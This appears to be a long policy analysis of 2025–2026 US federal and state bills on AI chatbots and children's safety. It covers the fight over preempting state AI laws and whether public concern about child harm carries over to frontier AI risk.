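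Hochul took the constitutional risk seriously with a bill that was not about children. In November 2026 she vetoed a bill that would have made every generative AI system warn users that its answers might be wrong. According to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, it passed almost unanimously, but trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and others lobbied against it. Hochul said it might violate free-speech protections because it would also apply to artistic work not meant to be factual. The vetoed bill required far less of companies than S 9051 does, but it covered far more products and users, and she considered it after her re-election campaign was over.

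## Congress, chatbot bills and the bargain over state AI laws

While California and New York were writing rules for chatbots, Congress was considering federal ones. The Trump administration also wanted Congress to override many state AI laws, and by June 2026 it was offering to support children's safety bills in return.

### The GUARD Act

Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, the month after his subcommittee heard from three parents about chatbots. Its full name is the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act. Four senators from both parties joined him at the start, and seven more had followed by December 10, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025). The bill has four main parts:

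- Companies may not provide AI companions to minors.
- They must verify the age of chatbot users.
- Their chatbots must tell users of all ages that they are not human and have no professional credentials.
- A company commits a crime if it knowingly or recklessly offers minors a chatbot that engages in sexually explicit conduct, or that solicits, induces or coerces them to harm themselves or commit violence.

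The ban covers only companions, but the new crimes cover AI chatbots in general, according to the summary in *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*, from Senator Blumenthal's office. OpenAI could therefore be prosecuted over ChatGPT even if a court decided that ChatGPT was not a companion.

The word "recklessly" matters because a chatbot company will hardly ever intend a child to be hurt. OpenAI's own tests have shown failures in difficult conversations about suicide, and a prosecutor might call it reckless to offer such a model to teenagers. But the prosecutor would also have to show that the chatbot solicited, induced or coerced self-harm, so failing to refer a child to a crisis line would not be enough.

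The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 22 votes to 0 on April 30, 2026. Civil liberties groups and privacy advocates have criticised its language as too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The full Senate does not appear to have voted on it by early December.

### The House and Senate packages

The House Energy and Commerce Committee combined 12 bills into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. It approved the first version in March 2026 by 28 votes to 24, with every Democrat opposed, as Axios reported in *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. In June the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, reached a compromise with its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone. The House passed the compromise version on June 29 under a fast-track procedure, with 11 votes more than the required two-thirds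 majority.

On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee approved four bills of its own, all by voice vote, so nobody recorded how individual senators voted.

| Bill | Main rules | Latest vote |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | No AI companions for minors, age verification, new crimes | Senate Judiciary Committee, 22–0 |
| KIDS Act | "Reasonable policies" against certain online harms, parental controls, a notice that a chatbot is AI | House, 267–117 |
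| Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) | A duty of care for online platforms, protective default settings for minors | Senate Commerce Committee, voice vote |
| CHATBOT Act | Parental consent for minors' accounts, strongest safety settings by default, crisis referrals | Senate Commerce Committee, voice vote |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | No advertising to minors through chatbots, limits on keeping memories of their conversations | Senate Commerce Committee, voice vote |
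| Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act | A study of AI toys and a federal action plan | Senate Commerce Committee, voice vote |

The two chambers disagreed mainly about the duty of care. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) lists threats of violence, sexual exploitation and drug sales among the harms the House bill covers. These are mostly things other people do to children online. The Senate's KOSA would also make platforms responsible for preventing depression, anxiety and eating disorders, which critics blame on the platforms' own design, including endless scrolling. Marsha Blackburn, its lead Republican sponsor, argued that without this duty companies would keep putting profit first.

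The duty of care is also harder to reconcile with the First Amendment, because a cautious platform may remove lawful posts. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called KOSA "a dangerous assault on free speech" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression objected even to the weaker House bill, which dropped the duty of care.

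Senator Blumenthal declared the House version "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, feared that using the name KOSA in two different bills would confuse people and help technology companies.

The senators also disagreed among themselves about chatbots. The GUARD Act would keep companion chatbots from minors whatever their parents thought, while the CHATBOT Act would let parents decide. Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee's chairman and a sponsor of the CHATBOT Act, said that companies would also have to notify a parent about a suicidal child, but only if the child's account was linked to a family account. Mullin (2026) objects in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that even this approach interferes too much in family life.

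Cruz and Cantwell had the same disagreement about chatbot memory that had arisen in California. Cruz wanted parents to be able to let a chatbot remember more, for instance to help a child learn a language, while Cantwell thought unlimited memory was dangerous for children. The committee also removed individuals' right to sue from the Youth AI Privacy Act, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). That is a serious loss for families, because much of what the public knows about chatbots and children has come from private lawsuits.

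### How child safety entered the fight over preemption

The White House and many congressional Republicans had wanted to restrict state AI laws since the spring of 2025. On July 1 that year, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Blackburn did much to defeat the moratorium. Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *A view from DC* that she had negotiated a shorter and narrower version, then withdrew her support a day later. She objected that it could let technology companies keep exploiting children and others.

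Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws tried again that winter, but Congress left it out of the annual defence bill, according to StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*. On December 11, 2025, President Trump instead issued an executive order telling his advisers to recommend a federal law that would preempt state AI laws conflicting with his policy of minimal regulation. Their proposal had to exempt state laws on children's safety, as well as some laws on data centres and state purchasing, according to Mondaq's *White House Releases National Legislative Policy Framework for AI*.

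This carve-out addressed the objection that had helped defeat the moratorium, but it only limited what the advisers could propose to Congress. Congress could still pass a different law, and the order gave no state law new protection.

The advisers' recommendation, published on March 20, 2026, asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* lists protecting children and empowering parents among the framework's seven aims. "Undue" is a vague word for a law that overrides other laws, because nearly every safety rule costs companies something and a court would have to decide which costs were excessive.

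### The June 2026 offer

On June 8, Axios reported that the White House was negotiating a deal in which Congress would preempt some state AI laws in exchange for White House support for the Senate's version of KOSA, age verification requirements and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorised digital copies of people. Blackburn led the talks for the Senate. Her spokesperson told Axios that the package was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety" (*White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws*, 2026).

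Both sides had something to gain from a deal. Preemption had failed on its own, and children's bills were popular. KOSA had 76 cosponsors in the Senate by August, according to K-12 Dive, but an earlier version had died in the House. White House support might have persuaded House Republicans to accept the duty of care.

White House officials met conservative and children's groups, and separately met companies that reportedly included Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. Schweppe, an advocate, said the groups expected the proposal to override most state rules on children and technology, and would support it only if strong federal rules replaced them. The groups also asked for the GUARD Act or similar rules on chatbots, according to *White House’s new push to block state AI* (2026), a news story reposted on a blog.

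KOSA mainly concerns social media, games, messaging and video services, and the published descriptions of the package included no general safety rules for companion chatbots. Unless negotiators added some, a broad preemption clause could have overridden California's chatbot law without replacing it with a federal one.

By late June, the House and Senate were still far from agreement, children's groups disliked preemption, and White House officials disagreed about how many state laws to override, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). The KIDS Act, which the House passed a few days later, did not preempt state AI laws.

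### Testing a carve-out on two California laws

Two California laws show how much depends on the wording of a carve-out. SB 243 regulates companion chatbots. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

If Congress overrode state AI laws but exempted child safety, as Trump's order proposed, SB 243's break reminders and limits on sexual content would survive because they apply only to users known to be minors. Its suicide protocol is harder to classify because it protects everyone. If courts applied the exemption to whole laws, they might well save all of SB 243 as a child-safety law. If they applied it to each duty separately, a company could argue that California may require the protocol for minors but not for adults.

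SB 53 would almost certainly be preempted, because a court would probably expect a law covered by the carve-out to deal with children in particular, and SB 53 does not. California could argue that a catastrophe would kill children too, but by that reasoning the carve-out would cover nearly every safety law and preemption would achieve very little.

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill released on June 4, 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, uses a different test. For three years it would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. SB 243 governs how companies run chatbots, so it would probably still apply to adults as well as children.

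| State rule | If Congress exempts children's safety | If Congress bars laws on developing models |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243: break reminders and sexual content limits for known minors | Survives | Probably survives |
| SB 243: suicide protocol for all users | Survives for minors, uncertain for adults | Probably survives |
| SB 53: published plans for catastrophic risks | Falls | Falls for three years |
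| SB 53: reports of critical safety incidents | Falls | Probably falls for three years |

The House draft might still threaten other children's laws. California's SB 1119 requires companies to assess the risks to children before they release a new chatbot, and a company could argue that this regulates development. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from Representative Obernolte's office, includes a supporter's promise that states could still protect children. A company could still challenge SB 1119 unless the House draft itself made that clear.

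SB 53 loses under both tests, but the House draft would replace some of it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft includes federal rules on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers, and creates a system of independent verification. Published accounts of the June offer list no comparable rules on frontier AI. A bargain without such rules would protect children from some familiar harms but give up state protection against catastrophes, which could also harm children.

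### The arguments over the bargain

Obernolte and Trahan defended national rules in an article that DLA Piper quotes in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). They argued that Americans' protection should not depend on where they live, because companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50. This argument is strong for frontier models, since a company cannot easily train a separate model for each state, and the strictest state may end up making the rules for people who cannot vote there. But it supports passing a good federal law, not cancelling state laws without replacing them, which would leave all Americans equally unprotected.

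The case for uniform rules is weaker for chatbots. Ambrose warns that a patchwork of state laws would make compliance complicated without protecting children well. That burden is real, but a company can follow the strictest state's rules everywhere or change a teenager's settings, which is much easier than retraining a model. The House compromise accepted some differences between state laws. Pallone described the KIDS Act as "a floor, not the ceiling", meaning that states could pass stronger laws.

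Even so, 44 state attorneys general warned that the KIDS Act could limit their power to enforce stronger protections, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Pallone's assurance should help them in court, but judges would give more weight to the bill's text. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cited the attorneys general when she voted against the bill.

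Opponents of the wider bargain fear that the industry will get immunity for everything else in exchange for children's bills. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would not go that far. Its ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI development should leave ordinary consumer protection and product liability law in place, and the states and families suing OpenAI rely largely on those laws. A broader clause might block them too, and outsiders could not check whether the June offer contained one because the negotiators had not published its text.

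The fear is more reasonable for new rules protecting adults. The Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology and seven partner organisations complained that the Senate's August bills would create no enforceable federal AI rules on discrimination, transparency or personal data for people of all ages. If Congress passed those bills and also blocked state AI laws, adults could have little protection designed for AI.

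A carve-out could also divide the opponents of preemption. Schweppe's account suggests that some children's groups would have accepted the trade if the federal rules were strong enough. People worried about frontier AI risk would then have lost some of their most persuasive allies, even though the state laws they cared about were the most likely to be preempted.

Some supporters of preemption thought the deal conceded too much. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, called it a "Pyrrhic victory" that would take away Americans' freedom to speak online, and urged the administration to walk away. Conservatives were divided too. One unnamed leader, who had reservations about preemption, described the deal as the White House's last chance to win over part of a "populist AI revolt", according to *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online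 Threats* (Mitchell, 2026).

### Congress after the midterms

By September, the Senate draft on unsafe frontier models was the bill most likely to preempt state AI laws. Stan reported that Cruz had cancelled a committee session planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Senator John Kennedy thought passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections and probably in the weeks after them.

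In November, supporters of children's bills turned to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that the Senate's version included a measure by Hawley and Richard Durbin to help victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms. The two senators had also just introduced a bill to stop companies from forcing cases about online harm to minors into private arbitration. A mother who had sued Character.AI complained about this practice at the 2025 hearing. Neither measure would set safety rules for chatbots.

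As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted neither chamber's children's package and had not preempted state AI laws. Any bill not passed by the start of January will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Democrats also won the attorney general's office in Iowa, Kansas and Texas, three of the states suing OpenAI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may move faster than Congress.

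Trump can still veto any bill the new Congress passes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, hopes the threat of a veto will produce light regulation that both parties can accept. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills and 11 short of the 67 needed to override a veto if every senator votes.

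## Why legislators act quickly on harm to children, and when they do not

New York passed a law on companion chatbots about seven months after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, and California passed one within a year. Congress had passed none by December 2026, more than two years after the suit. An explanation of why legislators act quickly on harm to children also has to account for delays like this one.

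In the table, "lasting rule" means the first new restriction on a company's own conduct that followed the triggering event and stayed in force. This definition excludes the FDA's 1996 cigarette rule, which the Supreme Court struck down. The votes are those of the California Senate and Assembly, as recorded in LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025).

| | Cigarettes | Juul | Character.AI | Meta's chatbots | ChatGPT |
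|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | JAMA papers, December 1991 | FDA calls youth vaping an epidemic, September 2018 | Garcia's suit, October 2024 | Reuters report, August 2025 | The Raines' suit, August 2025 |
| Strongest evidence | Reynolds papers on smokers as young as 14 | National surveys of students | Chat logs | The company's written rules | Chat logs and automatic flags |
| First company retreat | Joe Camel dropped, July 1997 | Mango, fruit and some other flavours withdrawn from shops, November 2018 | Stricter protections promised, October 2024 | Passages on flirting removed, August 2025 | Parental controls, September 2025 |
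| First lasting rule | National settlement, November 1998 | North Carolina settlement, June 2021 | New York budget law, May 2025 | SB 243, October 2025 | SB 243, October 2025 |
| Vote on that rule | None | None | No separate vote | 33–3 and 59–1 | 33–3 and 59–1 |
| What adults could still buy or use | The same cigarettes | The same device in fewer flavours | The full service | The full service | ChatGPT, though OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o |

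Newsom signed SB 243 356 days after Garcia sued. The cigarette settlement came almost seven years after the JAMA papers, and the Tobacco Control Act came seventeen and a half years after the papers.

These intervals exaggerate the difference because they compare a state law with a national settlement and an act of Congress. State legislators were also freer to act on chatbots than on cigarettes. Federal law preempted much of Massachusetts's attempt to regulate cigarette advertising, but no federal law blocked SB 243.

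Congress could act quickly even on nicotine when the law restricted shops and young buyers instead of manufacturers. In July 1992, seven months after the JAMA papers, it passed the Synar Amendment, which made part of each state's federal funding for drug and alcohol treatment depend on banning tobacco sales to minors. Congress also raised the national minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 about 15 months after the FDA called youth vaping an epidemic. By contrast, the first lasting rules on the manufacturers' conduct came from settlements that the companies signed, without a vote by legislators.

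New York's law of May 2025 doesn't fit the usual story of outrage either. Wilson Sonsini's *New York Passes Novel Law Requiring Safeguards for AI Companions* calls it the first law of its kind. The law requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human, and it covers adults as well as children. Legislators passed it as part of the state budget, along with rules on refunds and pricing, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *New York’s SFY 2025-26 Budget*. Only the attorney general can enforce it, whereas California lets injured users sue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025) explains.

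### Two frontier AI laws as a test

California's 2025 AI laws are evidence against the idea that harm to children makes legislators unusually fast. The state acted about as quickly on frontier AI risk, which had no child victims or grieving parents, as it did on companion chatbots. SB 53, the frontier AI law, took 265 days from introduction to signature, and SB 243, the companion chatbot law, took 256, according to the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* and its *Bill amending the California Business and Professions Code*. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, two weeks before SB 243.

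New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires the largest frontier AI developers to have safety protocols against severe risks. Governor Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, ten months before she signed the ban on companion features for minors. Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B* lists the votes on the RAISE Act, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists those on California's SB 53.

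| Law | Subject | Senate | Assembly | Days from final passage to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | 33–3 | 59–1 | 32 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier AI | 29–8 | 59–7 | 16 |
| New York S 9051 | Companion chatbots | 60–0 | 137–0 | 145 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier AI | 58–1 | 119–22 | 190 |

Bills on the two subjects also met similar setbacks in California. Newsom vetoed an earlier frontier bill, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024, and then convened the working group whose report led to SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. In October 2025 he vetoed AB 1064, the stricter chatbot bill, and 11 months later he signed its milder successor, Adam's Law.

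The children's bills faced less opposition. Four California legislators voted against SB 243 and 15 against SB 53. In New York, nobody voted against S 9051 and 23 voted against the RAISE Act. But both California bills received 59 votes in favor in the Assembly, where 20 members did not vote on SB 243, compared with 14 on SB 53. Some of them may have been absent. Still, the figures suggest that the charge of harm to children discouraged votes against a bill more than it attracted votes in favor.

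Concern for children's safety also led to more state laws than concern about frontier AI did. By September 1, 2026, 12 states had laws on companion chatbots, and three of those laws were already in effect (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). Only three states had frontier AI laws: California, New York and Illinois, whose governor signed one on July 6 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

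Sympathy for children may not explain all of that gap. A California law already reaches most of the handful of frontier developers, so a similar law in a fourth or fifth state adds little. A state has more reason to pass its own companion chatbot law if it wants its attorney general to protect its teenagers. States were also legislating on AI of every kind. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 109 AI laws enacted by July 1, of which at most about a tenth concern companion chatbots.

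Congress has not moved fast on either subject. An earlier Kids Online Safety Act died in the House after nearly every senator voted for it. The GUARD Act, which nobody opposed in committee, went onto the Senate's calendar on May 11, 2026, but does not appear to have had a vote since. Wide majorities are evidently not enough when the two chambers want different bills, and a senator gives up very little by voting for a bill the House will not pass.

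### A short causal chain and a known victim

Political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) that campaigns work best when they are about bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially when a short causal chain makes clear who is responsible. *New human rights issues* lists a short, clear causal chain among the features that successful human rights campaigns usually share. The wrongdoers in those campaigns were mostly governments, so applying the idea to companies goes somewhat beyond the original cases.

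It fits the contrast between cigarettes and chatbots well. A critic of Joe Camel had to connect a billboard to a first cigarette, the first cigarette to addiction, and addiction to cancer in middle age. In the Raine case, the alleged chain runs from ChatGPT's replies to Adam's death within months, and the replies exist in writing. OpenAI can challenge that chain in court by pointing to Adam's earlier distress, but legislators do not have to apply a court's standard of proof.

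A short chain of events between a product and its harm may help a campaign, but California passed SB 53 and New York passed the RAISE Act without one. Supporters of both laws were trying to prevent catastrophes that had not happened, and experts still dispute the chain of events that would lead to them.

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to care more about a particular victim than about an equally needy person known only as a statistic. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tested it without giving participants any personal details about the victims. In the laboratory, people gave more to compensate someone who had lost money if the recipient had already been chosen than if the recipient would be chosen later. Donors to a housing charity likewise gave more for a family already selected than for one the charity would select later.

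Later tests have supported the theory much less. In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 results and found only a weak effect, with a correlation of 0.05. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the results, allowing for journals' preference for positive findings, and put the effect close to zero. The same team tried to reproduce a well-known experiment from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) and found no effect, according to FORRT's entry of the same name.

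These experiments measured small donations by strangers, so they are weak evidence of how a senator responds to an afternoon of listening to a bereaved mother. But they weaken the claim that a name and a face are enough to move people. Known victims mattered for a more practical reason: Garcia and the Raines could sue, obtain documents and testify, and California's legislators could name a bill after Adam. No family could show that Joe Camel had made their child ill. Known victims are not necessary, though, since the case against Juul rested on surveys and the company still paid more than $1 billion.

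### What deserving groups actually receive

A common explanation is that politicians favour groups the public considers deserving, and that children are the most deserving. *Social Construction of Target Populations* (Schneider and Ingram, 1993) sets out the theory usually cited for this, which sorts groups by public image and political power and makes a less flattering prediction.

| | Good public image | Bad public image |
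|---|---|---|
| Powerful | Advantaged, such as business and the elderly | Contenders, such as the rich and big unions |
| Weak | Dependents, such as children and mothers | Deviants, such as criminals |

Politicians want to appear to side with dependents, but dependents have few votes and little money to offer in return. Schneider and Ingram therefore expect politicians to pass symbolic laws, provide information instead of resources, and leave problems to parents, companies or lower levels of government. They also expect officials to restrict dependents' choices to protect them.

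Much of the record fits this pattern. The states acted on chatbots, but Congress did not. SB 243 mainly requires notices, reminders and protocols. It requires companies to refer users to crisis services but does not fund those services. The 1998 settlement did not require the states to spend any of the money on keeping children from smoking. Age limits, which Congress accepted twice, restrict young buyers without changing the product.

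The theory also helps explain the limits of delegitimization. A successful campaign turns a company from an advantaged business into a contender, which is still powerful but no longer popular. Schneider and Ingram expect politicians to give contenders burdens that seem heavy to the public but have little practical effect. Legislators weakened both SB 243 and Adam's Law shortly before passing them, as the theory would predict.

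New York's S 9051 fits the theory less well, because it bans companion features and backs the ban with penalties, so it is not merely symbolic. There is also little research to compare these cases with, since scholars have rarely applied the theory to children, as Collins and Mead (2020) note in *Social Constructions of Children and Youth*.

### Sudden events, cheap remedies and existing laws

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that the public and officials learn about at the same time. The Reuters report on Meta was much like one, and officials responded to it within a day. But SB 243's author had introduced the bill more than six months earlier, on January 30, 2025, 100 days after Garcia sued. FTC Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had also called for a study of AI companions around the time New York passed its law, months before the report. The report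 brought attention and letters, and it probably hastened the FTC's study. But it doesn't explain why the first state laws existed, and it did not stop legislators from weakening SB 243.

The burden a remedy places on companies and users explains more. McCain's tobacco bill, which would have cost the industry and adult smokers a lot of money, failed despite appeals to protect children. Dropping a cartoon cost Reynolds little by comparison. SB 243 required companies to show a few messages and publish a protocol, while AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed, might have cut teenagers off from general assistants. The GUARD Act may face a similar difficulty. Hinduja (2026), in *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*, argues that the act's definition of a companion is broad enough to cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, even after the committee tried to narrow it.

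The explanation based on cost also fits the frontier AI laws, which none of the explanations based on children can do. SB 53 passed its first Senate vote 37–0. Its author then added the main transparency duties, and eight senators opposed the final version. Newsom's office titled its announcement *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presenting the law as good for the industry. In New York, Hochul at first proposed to rewrite the RAISE Act completely. Legislative leaders restored some of the original text but agreed to bring most of the act's language into line with California's, according to City & State (2025). The changes also cut the civil penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

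Many bills that would cost little never get a vote, so low cost does not explain why legislators chose these subjects. The most likely explanation is that accusing an industry of harming children gets a subject onto the agenda and discourages open opposition, and cost then largely decides which version of the bill survives. S 9051 is a partial exception because it looks expensive to obey, though it may cost less than it appears to for companies with a separate teenage version of their chatbot.

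Existing law mattered more for lawsuits than for legislation. Families could sue under product liability law and attorneys general under consumer protection statutes, so neither had to wait for a new law. In the 1990s, the FDA first had to establish that it had authority over cigarettes, and it failed. Chatbots also came after social media, and Hinduja thinks many policymakers regret how they handled social media and fear repeating the mistake. That would make them more willing to act on chatbots, whatever the evidence.

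### The moral panic objection

Sceptics distrust legislators' readiness to act on harm to children. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of fights between two groups of young people, the Mods and the Rockers, at English seaside towns in 1964. The damage was modest, but newspapers exaggerated it, and the police, the courts and politicians responded to the exaggerated version. Later sociologists made disproportion a central test of a moral panic, meaning that the reaction has to be much larger than the threat.

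The campaign against American comic books is a closer precedent because it targeted an industry. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comics for juvenile delinquency, a Senate subcommittee held hearings, and within months the publishers adopted a strict code of self-censorship. Carol Tilley, who examined Wertham's files decades later, found that he had altered and exaggerated his evidence. An industry's quick retreat is therefore weak evidence that the charge against it was true, since the industry may only have expected to lose more by fighting.

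Ambrose applies the objection to chatbots, arguing that legislators reflexively try to protect children from every new technology. Hinduja gives examples of old fears being applied to a new product. Denver's public schools blocked ChatGPT partly out of concern that a new group-chat feature might lead to cyberbullying, and Connecticut put its chatbot rules into a bill against "youth social media addiction".

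Some alarms about harm to children are nonetheless well founded. Critics of Joe Camel claimed more in 1991 than their evidence could support, but later research bore out the broader charge that cigarette marketing leads young people to smoke. A legislator who had dismissed the critics as hysterical would have been wrong on the most important point. Cohen himself later wrote that calling something a moral panic does not mean that it is imaginary. Neither Ambrose nor Hinduja thinks the danger from chatbots is imaginary. Ambrose sees a clear need for effective rules, and Hinduja wants the strictest rules to apply to companion apps.

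A response is best judged by whether it is in proportion to the specific harm, but nobody has measured the harm from chatbots well enough to tell. Hinduja and Justin Patchin found that nearly half of teenagers who used conversational chatbots had had at least one harmful experience. But their list runs from misinformation to the promotion of self-harm, so the figure might include teenagers who only got a wrong answer about history. The deaths in the lawsuits are few among many millions of users, and no one knows how many similar cases never reached a lawyer.

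Some responses are easier to justify than others when it is uncertain how common the harm is. A rule that a chatbot must not encourage a child to self-harm is justified even if such replies are very rare, because hardly anyone loses by it. Teenagers would lose far more if all minors were barred from ChatGPT, as Texas wants, so a ban needs much better evidence. The charge against Meta does not depend on how common the harm was, because the company had put the objectionable rules in writing.

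### Months and decades

The most important difference between cigarettes and chatbots is how long the injury takes. Cigarettes usually kill people decades after they start smoking. Sewell Setzer died less than 11 months after he first used Character.AI, and Adam Raine died about seven months after he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. Whether the chatbots caused those deaths is disputed.

Because smokers fell ill as adults, campaigners who accused cigarette companies of harming children had to focus on the age at which smoking began, as David Kessler did, and their case depended heavily on proof that the companies had recruited children. The alleged victims of chatbots were still children when they died, and their parents could go to court and to Congress while the company was still selling the product.

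A short interval has disadvantages for accusers too. Cigarettes change slowly, so decades of research on smokers still applied to the cigarettes on sale. But OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o before any jury had heard the Raines' case, and most of the evidence in the states' suits may concern a product that teenagers no longer use. If legislators wait for good studies, the chatbots studied may have been replaced by the time they act, but if they don't wait, they have to rely on a few lawsuits.

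Regulators can act even when a product causes no quick injury, as they did with Juul. They responded to how quickly vaping spread among teenagers, though its long-term harm was uncertain.

Chatbots may also harm children gradually, for instance by impairing how they learn to form friendships. According to Hinduja, researchers cannot yet say with confidence how different uses of AI affect young people's development. Such harm would take years to appear and would leave no single conversation to read out at a hearing, so legislators could well be as slow to act on it as they were on cigarettes.

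## Whether the charge carries over to frontier AI risk

Legislators find it hard to act on injuries that take years to appear, and the catastrophes that people fear from frontier AI have not happened. Some people who want limits on the most capable models therefore hope that anger about chatbots and children will help them get those limits. Parents who worry about chatbots might come to worry about losing control of AI too. Children's groups might campaign alongside groups that oppose superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A law written for children might also restrain frontier models, and a company accused of hurting teenagers might find it harder to defend itself against the charge that its systems endanger everyone. Any of these could happen without the others, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

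### Public concern

Campaigners have tested which warnings about AI people respond to. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (human extinction or a comparable disaster). Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best. Messages about children came second, and all three did about equally well. Existential risk came last overall. In the abstract, the researchers call it the weakest theme in every demographic group, but their results put it fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

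Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public over AI risks, and the paper recommends a campaign strategy that the results support. The method ranks messages against each other, so a respondent who finds all four alarming still has to reject one, and a low-ranked message may still have had an effect. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of each one matters, and one odd message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

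*The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* (Rogers, Levin and Eubanks, 2026) reports a similar result from Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies protest movements. In a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, the lab tested 11 arguments about AI and measured how willing people were to act. Environmental damage came first, with an index score of 100, and extinction came last, with 14. The lab did not test harm to children separately. Damage to relationships, the closest theme, scored 38, but people may feel quite differently about harm to a child than about loneliness in an adult.

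Social Change Lab also did this work for campaigners. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where charitable projects seek money, the lab promised evidence that AI safety advocates could use immediately. The proposal lists Climate Emergency Fund, which Eubanks runs, among the lab's donors. That fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI. These ties are a reason to treat the result about the environment with some care, but they give the lab no obvious motive to rank extinction last.

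Neither ranking shows that one concern leads to another. A mother may find a message about companion chatbots far more compelling than one about extinction and never connect the two.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, come closer to the question, but they tested the opposite direction, whether warnings of catastrophe change concern about present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants saw headlines about AI catastrophe, others saw headlines about present harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Those headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.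 In the first experiment they raised it slightly, but that effect weakened when the researchers repeated the test.

The two worries therefore do not seem to compete, which removes one objection to campaigning on both. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes this as the usual pattern. But people can hold both worries without one causing the other. Hoes and Gilardi found that answers about existential and immediate risks fell into two distinct groups, so a person could become much more worried about one without changing their view of the other.

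A direct test would have some participants read a story about a child harmed by a chatbot, then ask all participants about loss of control and rules for frontier models. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

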